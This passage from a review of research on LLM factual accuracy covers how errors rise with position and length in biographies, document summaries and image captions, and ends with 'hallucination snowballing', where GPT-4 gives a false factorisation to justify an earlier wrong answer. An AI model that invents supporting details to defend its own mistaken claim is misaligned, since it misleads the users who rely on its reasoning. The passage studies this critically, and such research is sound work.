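Longer texts have the same problem, because a cut near either end leaves very few claims on one side. An average LLaMA2-70B biography has close to 44 claims, 20 of them supported. If the first claim in such a text is supported, cutting after it gives a score of 1 on the left and 0.56 on the right, where 24 of the 43 claims are unsupported. The text therefore scores at least 0.78, the mean of the two, however the other 43 claims are arranged. LLaMA2-70B's average score is also 0.78.

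Opening claims are easy to get right. In one of Spataru and colleagues' examples, the first claim extracted from a biography of the rapper Iggy Azalea is that she was born.

Chance also produces early drift points. If the 44 claims are in random order, the first is true 45% of the time, and when it is, the best cut nearly always falls within the first four claims. The observed figure of 37% is therefore weak evidence that drift starts early. Spataru and colleagues found drift points concentrated at both ends of the texts, more at the beginning than at the end, but a random order would also concentrate them at the ends. Similar scores at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters don't show that larger models drift just as much, because the score expected by chance changes with precision.

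A simple fix is to require a minimum number of claims on each side of the cut. Spataru and colleagues tried minimums of up to five. With a minimum of three, about 45% of LLaMA2-70B's texts scored above 0.75. Some would score that high by chance. In the 44-claim example, 9% of random orders begin with three true claims, and all of those score at least 0.79. Since 45% is much higher than 9%, chance probably doesn't explain the order of claims in many of the real texts.

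Spataru and colleagues also ran a permutation test on the texts that scored at least 0.75. They shuffled each text's labels 1,000 times and counted how often the shuffled version scored as high as the original. Shuffling keeps the number of true and false claims the same, so it corrects for both overall precision and the choice of the best cut. They concluded that just over 40% of LLaMA2-70B's texts had statistically significant drift.

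The paper's main text puts the average probability that shuffling matched the original score below 0.02, but the appendix puts it below 0.02%, which is a hundred times smaller. Even the larger value would be good evidence against a random order. But an average doesn't show that every text passed, and testing only high-scoring texts makes low probabilities more likely.

A more serious problem is that shuffling treats claims as independent, when one mistake can produce several false claims. In the Azalea example, calling her mixtape *Ignorant Art* her debut album produced three false claims among the last four. Shuffling breaks up such clusters, so a text with clustered errors can look less random than its shuffled versions even if errors are no more common late than early. Shuffling whole sentences would be a fairer test. Another option is to score each text backwards as well as forwards.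 Without drift, the two scores would be the same on average, however clustered the errors were.

The score shows that many of LLaMA2-70B's biographies had their true claims concentrated near the start, but not that a typical biography stays accurate for a while and then goes wrong. A biography that opens with a few easy claims and then mixes true and false ones evenly would also score highly.

Results for different people support this caution. The scores formed a single bell-shaped distribution for very well-known people but split into a high group and a low group for little-known people. Spataru and colleagues suggested that the model either knew a few facts and then began inventing others, or had only a vague idea of the person and mixed true and false claims throughout.

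### Models from 2025 and 2026

Most newer measurements also show accuracy falling as a biography goes on. In 2026, Chakrabarti found error rates rising through biographies in nine of eleven open models from the Qwen3, OLMo 3 and Llama 3 families, with no clear change in the other two.

Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval*, found that the share of false claims didn't rise consistently towards the end of an answer. They checked this as a side question while developing a way to detect false claims from a model's internal activity. Llama 3.1 8B answered questions from WildHallucinations, a collection of topics that real users had asked chatbots about, and a larger Llama model labelled the claims. Chakrabarti tested the same model on topics from the same collection and found that its error rate nearly doubled from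 start to end.

The two studies used different verifiers, but two other differences may matter more. Vazhentsev and colleagues report accuracy by position only for answers of up to 12 claims, because they had too few longer ones for a reliable comparison. Their results therefore wouldn't show a decline that takes dozens of claims to develop. They also discarded about a fifth of the claims as too vague to check alone. For example, they removed a claim that the musician Moby "rose to international fame" because it used "he" instead of his name. Writers tend to name a person at the start and use pronouns afterwards, so this filter probably removed more late claims than early ones.

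In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) tested more than 50 models, including larger commercial ones such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models were generally more accurate early in an answer than late. Instead of writing biographies, they did tasks such as multiplying matrices, predicting the output of a computer program and translating a strand of DNA into its complementary strand. A program could calculate the one correct answer to each task, so no verifier had to judge the models' answers.

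The DNA task is a useful comparison because it doesn't depend on obscure facts. Each letter has a fixed partner (A with T, C with G), so the thousandth letter is as easy to translate as the first. If accuracy falls later in the answer, the cause can't be that the model started with what it knew best.

But the scoring rule can also make accuracy appear to fall over the course of an answer. Amit and colleagues compared each item in the answer with the correct item at the same position. If a model leaves out one letter near the beginning, every later letter is one place off, and many count as wrong even though the model translated them correctly. Amit and colleagues also tried a method that realigns the two sequences, and found that it changed the results on some tasks. They kept strict matching as the more realistic test. That is reasonable for a DNA strand or a table of numbers, but less so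 for a biography, because leaving out a person's second job doesn't make the third one false.

None of these studies shows how accuracy changes with position in biographies by the leading commercial models of 2026. Chakrabarti also switched off thinking in the models that offered it. If a model used thinking to list facts about a person and drop the uncertain ones, its accuracy might change less with position, or it might just write a shorter biography.

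### Why observation can't separate position from content

Early and late claims are about different things, and a position curve mixes the effect of being late with the effect of being about something else. Suppose claims come in several kinds, such as birth dates, jobs and minor awards. The error rate at position t is then

P(false at t) = the sum over kinds c of P(kind c at t) × P(false, given kind c and position t)

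The curve shows only the overall error rate at each position. That rate can rise because the mix of claim types changes, because claims of the same type become less accurate later in the biography, or both.

For example, suppose 5% of claims about well-known facts and 40% of claims about obscure ones are false, wherever they appear. If 90% of the opening claims are about well-known facts, 8.5% of the opening claims will be false. If only 20% of the closing claims are about well-known facts, 33% of the closing claims will be false. The error rate almost quadruples, even though neither a claim's position nor earlier errors affect its accuracy. With suitable numbers, the same curve would appear if the mixture stayed constant but each error made later ones more likely.

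A thousand times as many biographies would give a more precise curve, but both explanations would still fit it. A better verifier wouldn't distinguish between them either, though it would remove some false alarms about obscure claims.

Comparing claims of the same kind, such as early and late birth dates, would be an improvement, but it is difficult because hardly any biographies put the birth date at the end, and those that do may be unusual in other ways. Minor awards are just as rare in opening sentences. Even within one kind of claim, a model listing an actor's films will probably start with the famous ones, so the tenth film will be more obscure than the first.

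As a long answer progresses, its content changes, and the model's input also contains more text and more errors. Amit and colleagues point out that the length of the answer so far and its correctness naturally vary together, so researchers can't separate their effects by observation alone.

A researcher could change the request to test whether late claims are worse because they are obscure. They could ask for the same fact at the beginning of one biography and at the end of another. They could also tell the model to start with a person's obscure later career and finish with the birth date. If obscurity is the cause, accuracy should improve towards the end of the reordered biography.

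## Accuracy by position when the model works from a document or an image

A model that summarises a document or describes an image has the facts in its input, so it doesn't need to recall them from training. If its later claims are still less accurate than its earlier ones, running out of recalled facts can't be the whole explanation. The model could, however, run out of details that are easy to summarise or see, leaving harder ones for its later claims.

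### Summaries of long documents

Yang and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o mini to summarise Wikipedia articles of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They asked for short summaries of 100 to 200 words and long ones of up to 30% of the article's length. A program scored each claim from 0 to 1 by its best match with any one piece of the source.

In Llama's long summaries of 8,000-token articles, the last fifth scores lowest, though the paper gives two different sets of scores. The main text lists 0.76, 0.70, 0.72, 0.69 and 0.61 for the five parts. The appendix lists 0.74, 0.79, 0.74, 0.77 and 0.67 for Llama and assigns the main text's scores to GPT-4o mini. Two appendix tables agree on this, so the label in the main text is probably wrong.

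The table below averages the appendix figures over all eight article lengths. The gap is the average for the first four fifths minus the figure for the last fifth, in points.

| Model | 1st fifth | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Last | Gap, long summaries | Gap, short summaries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 8.3 | 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 7.2 | 5.3 |
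| GPT-4o mini | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 8.4 | 9.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.7 | 4.8 |

GPT-4o mini's scores fall steadily, as they might if errors built up through the text. Llama's scores stay level for the first four fifths of the text and then drop, which suggests that the ending differs in some way. Models often end a summary with a general statement about the subject. Because the program compares each claim with one piece of the source at a time, a closing sentence that accurately combines several sections could still get a low score.

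Mistral's short summaries got worse at the end for seven of the eight article lengths, but its long ones show no consistent decline. When summaries are divided into fifths, the gap was larger in long summaries for only two of the four models, although Yang and colleagues describe the problem as more severe in long summaries. Scores do keep falling when counted by sentence number, dropping below 0.6 when a model writes 45 sentences about an 8,000-token article. The researchers discarded long summaries that repeated sentences or whole paragraphs, so the figures don't cover them.

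The pattern also appeared outside Wikipedia. Llama's long summaries of scientific papers from arXiv and PubMed, and of government reports, had average gaps of 5 to 8 points.

Yang and colleagues tested whether any summary becomes less faithful as it moves on to minor details, using news articles from the CNN/Daily Mail collection, which come with summaries written by people. Faithfulness scores for the human summaries dipped in the middle and recovered, while Llama's fell below 0.6 at the end, so a late decline is not inevitable. But the human summaries are lists of highlights, usually without a conclusion, so Llama's drop could still come from the way it ends a text.

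### The attention explanation

Attention is the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it computes the next one. Yang and colleagues suggest that as a summary grows, the model attends more to its own text and less to the document, and so makes more errors. They divided the input and output into blocks of 100 tokens and measured the average attention between these blocks and the first, middle and last sentences of the summary. In Llama, the average for the last sentence was nearly four times the average for either the first or the middle one. In Mistral, the averages for all three sentences were similar.

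Some shift of attention from the document to the model's own output is unavoidable, because attention weights add up to one and the model has no earlier output to attend to when it writes the first word of a summary. If a model spread its attention evenly over a 7,000-token document and a 1,100-token summary, the summary's share would rise from zero to about 14% by the end.

The comparison shows only a correlation across two models. Llama and Mistral also differ in their training and perhaps in how they end summaries. Even if attention had nothing to do with errors, the model with the bigger shift in attention would have a 50% chance of being the one that declined. The ending could also cause both the shift and the decline, because a sentence that sums up the summary has to draw on the summary and may not match any single passage in the document.

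Mistral's short summaries are another difficulty, because their accuracy declines more than that of its long ones even though they contain less of the model's own text. A better test would make a model rely more on the document and check whether its late errors become rarer. One of the remedies that Yang and colleagues tried comes close to this.

### Four remedies

Yang and colleagues tried four methods on Wikipedia articles of 7,000 tokens, with Llama as the baseline.

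| Method | Average of first four fifths | Last fifth | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 0.74 | 0.64 | 10.3 |
| Summarising in chunks | 0.77 | 0.75 | 2.0 |
| LongWriter | 0.77 | 0.70 | 6.5 |
| MInference | 0.76 | 0.69 | 7.0 |
| AdaCAD | 0.80 | 0.64 | 15.8 |

Summarising in chunks worked best. The method, BooookScore, cuts the article into 2,048-token pieces, summarises each separately and merges the summaries in stages. This shortens both what the model reads and what it writes at each step, so the result doesn't show which of the two matters. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that chunking avoids writing a long text directly from a long source.

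AdaCAD compares the model's predictions with and without the document and favours tokens that the document makes more likely. It raised the scores for the first four fifths of the summary but left the last fifth at 0.64. If the document's weakening influence caused the late errors, AdaCAD should have helped most at the end, so this result counts against the simple version of the attention explanation, although it comes from one experiment with one model. It also shows that the gap between early and late scores is a poor measure of quality, because AdaCAD and chunking have different gaps but the same average over the whole summary, 0.77.

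LongWriter, a version of Llama trained to write at length, produced summaries averaging 3,291 words, compared with 834 for ordinary Llama. Its modest gap is misleading because its score had already fallen from 0.81 in the third fifth of the summary to 0.63 in the fourth. MInference, which processes long inputs faster by computing only part of the attention, narrowed the gap by about 3 points.

### Position in the input

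Yang and colleagues distinguish their finding from the better-known "lost in the middle" problem, which concerns position in the input. Models tend to use information in the middle of a long input less well than information at its beginning or end.

The effects of input position and output position can overlap, because a summary often follows the order of its source. If the model used the middle of the document badly, the middle of such a summary would be the weakest part. For Llama, Qwen and GPT-4o mini, the weakest part was the end, and there was a gap even with articles of 1,000 tokens. Moving the document's last section to the front could separate the two effects. Errors caused by input position would then affect a different section, while errors caused by output position would stay at the end of the summary.

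### Invented objects in image descriptions

A vision-language model accepts images as well as text. Its best-studied error is object hallucination, which means mentioning something that isn't in the picture. Most researchers count these errors with CHAIR, a program that finds object words in a caption and compares them with a list of the objects in the image.

Invented objects tended to appear late even in the short captions of earlier systems. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018) found them at the sixth position in the sentence on average, which leaves little room for errors to build up. Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, found the same tendency in longer descriptions and suggested accumulating mistakes as a plausible cause. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention*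 (2025) also reports that invented objects become more common later in a description, except in roughly the last tenth, where models tend to describe the mood of the scene and mention fewer objects, real or invented.

Position alone can serve as an error detector. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this on 5,000 images with six models in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*. They measured the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen invented object as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 50%. Treating objects as more suspicious the later they were mentioned scored 79.7% on average, while five methods that use signals from inside the model averaged between 73% and 81%.

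Chen and colleagues then told the models to describe the smallest or hardest-to-see things first and the prominent objects afterwards. Invented objects then came much earlier. For the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, an open model that many of these studies use, an object's position in the description became no better at detecting inventions than simple measures of the model's uncertainty. For a fair comparison, they mainly scored objects that the model mentioned under both instructions. Errors therefore don't depend only on how much text comes before them, though the strength of the effect varied between models.

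Object size could explain the errors that appear late in image captions. Feng, Tang and colleagues (2024) found in *Do More Details Always Introduce More Hallucinations in LVLM-based Image Captioning?* that models mention smaller and smaller objects as a caption goes on. Small objects are harder to recognise, so these late errors could be the visual equivalent of errors about obscure facts.

In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) cropped images to about a third of their area. The first errors then came before their usual late position in the description, and invented objects generally appeared earlier too. The same happened when they put two sentences of description in the prompt and asked for other details. They suggest that the model had less left to describe and turned sooner to things it couldn't identify. The cropping result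 supports this explanation better than the prompt result, because the added sentences also put more text before the answer.

They also gave each model five different prompts for the same image. On average, about 70% of the mentions of invented objects involved an object that the model invented under more than one prompt, even though the preceding text differed. Those errors seem to depend more on the image and the model's learned associations with it than on a particular earlier mistake.

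### Attention to the image

The attention explanation for summaries came from research on images, where some studies had found that models attend less to the image when they name an invented object. Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026), in *HaloProbe*, showed that this comparison is misleading. In LLaVA-1.5, attention to the image falls as the caption goes on, for both real and invented objects. At the same position in the caption, the model often attends to the image at least as much when it names an invented object as when it names a real one.

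Invented objects can receive more attention than real ones at each position in a caption but less on average, an effect known as Simpson's paradox. In a made-up example, real objects receive 10 units of attention early in a caption and 5 late, while invented ones receive 11 and 6. If 80% of real objects but only 20% of invented ones come early, the averages are 9 for real objects and 7 for invented ones. The average is lower for invented objects only because more of them come late.

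Zheng and colleagues likewise found that the share of attention going to the image was a weak detector, scoring between 45% and 64% on the measure that Chen and colleagues used, while position scored about 71%. For images at least, the evidence is against total attention as an explanation. More detailed attention patterns can still help, and Zohrabi and colleagues use them in their detector.

### Are longer descriptions worse?

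Some of the errors counted late in captions are mistakes by CHAIR, the program that marks invented objects. Feng and colleagues checked by hand the objects it had marked in LLaVA-1.5's captions of 500 images and judged more than 55% of the marks unjustified. CHAIR marked a passenger as invented when a caption mentioned seats for waiting passengers, and a car when a caption said there were no cars. It also marked real objects, such as a laptop's keyboard, that the people describing the image had left out. Detailed captions contain more of these cases, so CHAIR exaggerates how much errors increase with detail.

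Feng and colleagues thought earlier text could mislead a model. In one example, LLaVA-1.5 counted five people in a scene, but four when they hid the model's first sentence, which contained the word "several". They therefore had models generate separate facts about an image in parallel and then combine them. By their own measures, the resulting descriptions generally covered more of the image. Precision stayed within about a point of ordinary decoding on a 100-point scale, rising in two models and falling in the third. This suggests that extra detail needn't bring more errors.

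Training can also weaken the link between length and error rate. In *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025), a version of LLaVA-NeXT trained to prefer more accurate descriptions had a lower error rate at 80% of the maximum length than the original model had at 40%.

Error rates also differ widely between models. In *HalDec-Bench*, Saito, Shinoda and colleagues (2026) had people label about 104,000 sentences, mostly from captions by a range of models. GPT-5 made errors in 6.5% of its sentences, and the older ShareGPT in 26.6%. If those rates held at any length, a GPT-5 caption could be four times as long as a ShareGPT caption and contain about as many sentences with errors.

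The same study found that two automatic verifiers, GPT-4o and Llama 4, gave higher scores to sentences from the beginning of a caption, whether or not the sentences were correct. They did so even though they received each sentence separately, along with the image. Opening sentences tend to be generic, which may make them look more plausible. This bias can create or exaggerate a measured decline in accuracy.

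## Experiments that vary the length of the answer

Researchers can test whether longer answers are less accurate by asking a model about the same subject several times and changing only the length they request. Zhao and colleagues did this with an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, then tested three explanations for the result.

### Biographies of 100 to 500 words

The topics were the 183 people from Min and colleagues' study and 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, the Palace of Versailles and the International Monetary Fund. For each topic, GPT-4o wrote answers of about 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 words, always choosing its most likely next token. The verifier BAFE then labelled the claims.

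In biographies, precision fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For the other subjects, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%. The drop was much larger in biographies, but the error rate rose by a similar proportion in both cases, from 5.5% to 9.5% in biographies and from 1.9% to 3.1% for the other subjects.

The prompt instructed GPT-4o to include only accurate information, but also to be comprehensive and detailed. It didn't include an option to stop early if the model had little information to give. A chatbot without a required length might write less about an obscure person, so the effect could be smaller in ordinary use.

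### The accuracy of the added text

The precision of a 500-word answer is an average that includes its accurate opening, so it hides how accurate the extra text is. We can estimate that if we assume that the number of claims per word stays constant and that a longer answer consists of the shorter one plus new text. If an answer of m words has precision pₘ and one of n words has precision pₙ, the precision of the added text is

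(n × pₙ − m × pₘ) ÷ (n − m)

The table applies this to the biographies, with 20 claims per 100 words. A different number would change the counts but not the percentages.

| Part of the biography | Claims | Errors | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First 100 words | 20 | 1.1 | 94.5% |
| Next 100 words | 20 | 2.0 | 89.9% |
| Next 300 words | 60 | 6.4 | 89.4% |
| All 500 words | 100 | 9.5 | 90.5% |

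Nearly all of the decline comes early. The second hundred words are about 90% accurate, and the next three hundred about 89%. If the error rate had kept rising evenly from claim to claim, the drop of 2.3 points between 100 and 200 words would have grown to 9.2 points by 500 words, and precision would have fallen to 85.3%.

The error count grows faster than the length. A biography five times as long contains about 8.6 times as many errors, and the figure for the other subjects is about 8.2. But the longer biography also has almost five times as many true claims, with eight or nine more true claims for each additional error.

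Longer answers can also change claims made in shorter ones, as an example from Zhao and colleagues shows. GPT-4o wrote five biographies of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru. The 100-word version dates his appointment as Chief Justice of the Andhra Pradesh High Court to February 2010. The 200-, 300- and 400-word versions give 2009, which is wrong, and the 500-word version gives February 2010 again. The year of his earlier appointment in Jammu and Kashmir also changes, from 1997 to 1994 to 2000. The estimates for added text therefore combine new claims with changes to old ones.

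### Testing for error propagation

Zhao and colleagues used biographies to test three possible causes: error propagation, facts exhaustion and long context. They use "long context" to mean that a model becomes less accurate simply because it has more text to take into account.

For error propagation, they began with correlations between errors. They gave each supported claim a 0 and each unsupported claim a 1, and measured how closely the labels of claims k places apart were related:

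rₖ = [sum of (xₜ − x̄)(xₜ₊ₖ − x̄) for t = 1 to N − k] ÷ [sum of (xₜ − x̄)² for t = 1 to N]

Here xₜ is the label of claim t, N is the number of claims, and x̄ is the biography's own error rate. Neighbouring claims had a correlation of about 0.1 in GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, and 0.18 in Llama 3.1 8B. The correlation was close to zero for claims further apart. The researchers concluded that errors have a weak effect on later claims, and that this effect soon disappears.

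Comparing each claim with the biography's own error rate is a good choice because it controls for how difficult the subject is. But several claims from one sentence can share one mistake, so a correlation of 0.1 may overstate how much errors spread.

The zero correlations at longer distances are weaker evidence than they look, because the test could easily miss a large, lasting rise in errors. Suppose the error rate triples halfway through a 60-claim biography, from 5% to 15%. The correlation between claims a few places apart would still be less than 0.03, because the label of any single claim is mostly a matter of chance. Using the biography's own average lowers the estimate by nearly 0.02, which leaves about 0.01. With 183 biographies, random variation could move the result by about 0.02 in either direction.

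Zhao and colleagues also tested propagation experimentally. They had a model rewrite the first sentence of each biography to include a small error. In their example, Harrison Ford's birth date changes from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943. GPT-4o then completed the biography from either the original sentence or the falsified one.

| First sentence | Its own precision | Precision of the second sentence | Precision of everything after the first | Claims after the first |
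| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 97.08% | 92.01% | 90.79% | 60.4 |
| Falsified | 82.95% | 91.50% | 91.17% | 58.6 |

The text after a falsified sentence had slightly fewer errors, with an average of 5.2 instead of 5.6. This is good evidence that a small factual error at the start doesn't make the whole biography unreliable. However, with 11,000 claims in each group, chance would produce a difference of about this size (0.38 points), so the result is also compatible with slight harm.

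The planted errors were deliberately mild. The rewriting prompt told the model to change details such as places, dates and minor career facts, and to leave the main point alone. Hardly anything later in a biography of Harrison Ford depends on his exact birth date. If the first sentence had called him a novelist, the model would have had to either contradict that claim or make up novels for him.

One of the paper's examples shows GPT-4o recovering easily from a planted error. The falsified sentence placed the radio host Mike Trivisonno in Cincinnati instead of Cleveland. The next sentence put his show on a Cleveland station, and the biography ended by calling him one of Cleveland's most iconic radio personalities. The new biography also left out his birth date, which GPT-4o had got wrong in the original. Leaving out a wrong date raises precision, but it is little evidence of whether the planted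 error spread.

The set-up also differs from ordinary writing in two ways. GPT-4o received the first sentence as part of the user's request, and it may treat a user's mistake differently from its own. It always chose the most likely next token, whereas chatbots usually pick tokens partly at random. Picking at random can produce unlikely mistakes that the model then has to continue from, and this experiment didn't include such mistakes.

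### Testing for long context

To test whether the amount of earlier text matters, Zhao and colleagues asked for biographies in two sections. The first section covered the person's early life or personal life and varied from about 100 to 500 words. The second always covered the person's career in about 200 words, and they scored only this section.

The precision of the career section stayed near 92.5% as the text before it grew longer. After a section on early life, it was 92.50% with 100 words of earlier text and 92.26% with about 400. After a section on personal life, it rose from 92.49% with about 150 words to 92.79% with 450.

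This is the cleanest of the tests because, unlike studies of finished biographies, it moves the same kind of content to a later position. It also provides evidence against error propagation. The longer opening sections probably contained many false claims, since 400-word sections on early life and personal life were only 82.5% accurate on average in another of the paper's experiments. But the career sections that followed were no less accurate as a result.

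However, a new heading and topic may keep earlier errors from affecting what the model writes next. A false claim about someone's schooling could affect the next claim about their schooling without affecting the list of jobs. The experiment also used at most about 500 words of earlier text, so it can't rule out a decline in accuracy over thousands of words.

### Testing for facts exhaustion

If GPT-4o runs out of reliable facts, it should do worse when it writes a long answer about one topic than when it splits the same number of words between two. Zhao and colleagues compared 400-word answers about a single topic, such as early life, with 400-word answers that gave 200 words to each of two topics. They used both orders of the topics and pooled the claims, so that each topic contributed the same number of words to the single-topic and two-topic answers.

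Answers covering two topics had higher precision than answers covering one in all three pairings, by 2.25 to 2.86 percentage points. Precision rose from 86.02% to 88.27% for early life and career, and from 82.49% to 85.35% for early life and personal life. If a 400-word section consists of a 200-word section plus new text, its second half is less accurate than its first by about 4.5 points in the first of these pairings and 5.7 points in the second.

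All the answers were about 400 words long, so total length can't explain the difference. The difference depends on how much the model writes about one topic. This result fits both facts exhaustion and error propagation within a topic. A false claim about a person's childhood can affect more later claims in a 400-word account of that childhood than in a 200-word one. The long-context test can't rule out this second explanation, because it changed the topic before measuring accuracy.

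The experiment also didn't measure GPT-4o's knowledge, which Zhao and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Many people in the sample may not have enough published about their early life to fill 400 words. In the paper's example, GPT-4o wrote that the actor Doug Sheehan's childhood in Southern California exposed him to the entertainment industry from a young age. This could be a guess made to reach the requested length. It could also be true but missing from the sources that BAFE searches, in which case it would not show that GPT-4o had run out of facts.

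The misdated appointment in Kakru's biography is a poor example of exhaustion, although Zhao and colleagues use it as one. GPT-4o had the information, because it gave the right year in its shortest answer, but it gave the wrong year in a longer one.

The accuracy of the added text also does not quite fit this explanation. It levels off at about 90% after the first hundred words, but it should keep falling if the model keeps turning to facts that it recalls less reliably. GPT-4o may recall a few facts about each person very reliably and many more less reliably, with little difference among those. It may also pad its longer answers with statements that are hard to get wrong. For example, the longer biographies of Kakru praise his integrity and commitment to justice several times.

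A more direct test would be to ask the model about each fact separately, in a fresh conversation, and check whether it is wrong more often about the facts it adds in longer answers than about those it also includes in shorter ones.

*The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, from 2025, comes close to this. It compares models' accuracy on the same facts when they are requested one at a time and when they are requested all together in a single long answer. Almost all the models, which had between 1 and 12 billion parameters, were more accurate when they answered one question at a time. In the combined answers, accuracy fell by about 5% with each position in the list of requests. The prompt determined which facts the models had to give, so they couldn't begin with the ones they were most likely to get right. The paper suggests that handling several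 requests at once puts a growing load on the model. That explanation doesn't fit well with the steady accuracy of GPT-4o's career sections, though GPT-4o is a stronger model and had only two topics to cover.

### Answers based on documents and images

Asking for more detail can reduce accuracy even when the model doesn't need to recall anything. Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, gave GPT-5.1 a set of 50 questions and passages that a search system had found. They changed only the instruction about length and measured the share of the model's claims that the passages supported.

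| Instruction | Average length in tokens | Faithfulness | Faithfulness after adjusting for length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer in one short sentence | 40 | 0.823 | 0.714 |
| Answer from the passages | 62 | 0.862 | 0.791 |
| Answer in detail, with supporting facts | 249 | 0.644 | 0.824 |

The detailed answers were clearly the least faithful, though the shortest weren't the most faithful. If claims per token stayed constant, the passages supported only about 57% of the claims added between 62 and 249 tokens. Faithfulness dropped most on SQuAD, where a short phrase from a Wikipedia paragraph can answer each question. Once GPT-5.1 had given that phrase, it had little left to add from the passage, and its detailed answers scored only 0.539. On HotpotQA, where the model has to combine two paragraphs, faithfulness was only weakly linked to length, but there were only ten questions.

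Levy and colleagues also adjusted the scores statistically for length, which reversed the order. They argue that short answers score well because they contain fewer claims to check. But faithfulness is the share of claims that have support, so if every claim were equally likely to have it, the number of claims wouldn't affect the average score. The instructions were also meant to change length, so adjusting for it removes most of the effect the experiment was designed to measure.

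Summaries can become longer without becoming less faithful overall. Yang and colleagues set a length limit for Llama's long summaries that was eight times higher for 8,000-token articles than for 1,000-token ones. Overall faithfulness was 83.3% for the shortest articles and 86.8% for the longest, with no clear trend between them. Llama's summaries still became less faithful towards the end, so faithfulness depended on position within the summary but not on the summary's overall length.

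The result doesn't contradict Zhao and colleagues' findings, because the longer articles also gave Llama more to summarise. If longer answers are less accurate because models run out of material, accuracy needn't fall when the material grows along with the answer. Zheng and colleagues instead reduced the material by cropping images, and models made errors sooner.

*Evaluation and Analysis of Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023), an early study of image descriptions, found that length had only a small effect. The hallucination rate rose from 33.1% to 37.0% as the maximum length of a description went from 128 to 1,024 tokens. Many descriptions may not have changed at all, because a maximum only cuts off those that would have run longer. The wording of the request made more difference, with average rates ranging from 26.3% to 45.2% among four prompts. The lowest rate came from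 a request for a caption, which also produced relatively short answers.

Zhao and colleagues cite Zhou and colleagues as finding that longer image descriptions don't contain more hallucinations, but the evidence in Zhou and colleagues' appendix is about where in a description hallucinations occur. On 5,000 images, invented objects were concentrated near the end of both short and long descriptions, and the researchers concluded that asking for shorter descriptions wouldn't remove the pattern. This doesn't show whether longer descriptions have higher error rates.

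### When longer answers are more accurate

An instruction about length can also change what the model writes about. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) used LongFact, a set of prompts for long factual answers. Raising the maximum length didn't lengthen the answers, so the researchers added a requested length and structure to the prompt. At a limit of 256 tokens, this cut the hallucination rates of two chat models from 83.6% to 12.3% and from 72.8% to 14.8%. The rate for a model without chat training, which didn't follow the instruction, fell only from 92.9% to 90.4%. The drops in the chat models are much larger than the four points that Zhao and colleagues measured in biographies. An experimenter who changes the structure of an answer along with its length can't attribute the result to length.

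Levy and colleagues also compared two prompts on the same questions. One asked for a single concise sentence, and the other asked the model to cite a supporting passage for each claim and to say when the passages weren't sufficient. The second prompt produced longer answers, which scored 16 to 18 points higher. Asking for more evidence seems to have a very different effect from asking for more detail.

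Differences between models are even harder to interpret, because models vary in much more than length. *Beyond Precision* (2026) measured both precision and recall, the share of important facts that an answer includes. On LongFact, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote the longest answers and had higher recall but lower precision. On biographies, it had the highest precision and recall. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) compared models that use thinking with similar ones that don't. QwQ-32B gave more detail than Qwen2.5-32B but had lower precision (38.3% compared with 51.4%). DeepSeek-R1 was also less accurate than DeepSeek-V3, but it gave less detail, so extra detail can't explain its errors.

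In *Phare* (2025), a set of safety tests, most models gave more false information when the prompt told them to be concise. Language models graded the answers, and such graders tend to favour longer text, so the researchers checked by hand 50 answers written with the instruction and 50 written without it. They found three grading errors in each group, which makes a large bias towards longer answers unlikely. The result may be because correcting a misconception takes more words than going along with it. A model with room for only one sentence may answer the question without correcting its false assumption.

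## Committing to a wrong answer and then justifying it

A slightly wrong first sentence made little difference to GPT-4o's biographies, perhaps because little of the later text depended on it. An error could do more harm if the model goes on to defend it. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) studied this case in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* and coined the term "hallucination snowballing".

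In their opening example, Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether 9677 is prime. It answered "No" and gave the factorisation 13 × 745. Both claims are false, since 9677 is prime and 13 × 745 is 9685. When the researchers asked in a new session whether 13 divides 9677, GPT-4 correctly answered no. They think it gave the false factor to stay consistent with its first word, "No", and not because it lacked the knowledge.

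### Why some questions invite snowballing

The researchers expected snowballing when a model states its answer before its reasons and the answer is too hard to work out in a single step.

Chatbots, like people, often say yes or no before they explain. GPT-4 opened with "Yes" or "No" 95.67% of the time, and ChatGPT 98.40%. That answer stays in the context, and the text that follows usually gives a reason for it. If the model has said "No, 9677 is not prime", any factorisation it offers as a reason will also be false, because 9677 is prime. It can avoid this second error only by leaving out the specifics or taking its answer back. GPT-4 took an answer back in only a few cases.

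The other condition is that a model can do only a limited amount of work before it writes its first word. To check by hand whether 9677 is prime, you could divide it by every prime up to 97, which takes 25 divisions. A model can write out these divisions one after another. But if its first word is the answer, it has to do all the work in the calculation that produces that word, and that calculation has a fixed number of layers however hard the question is.

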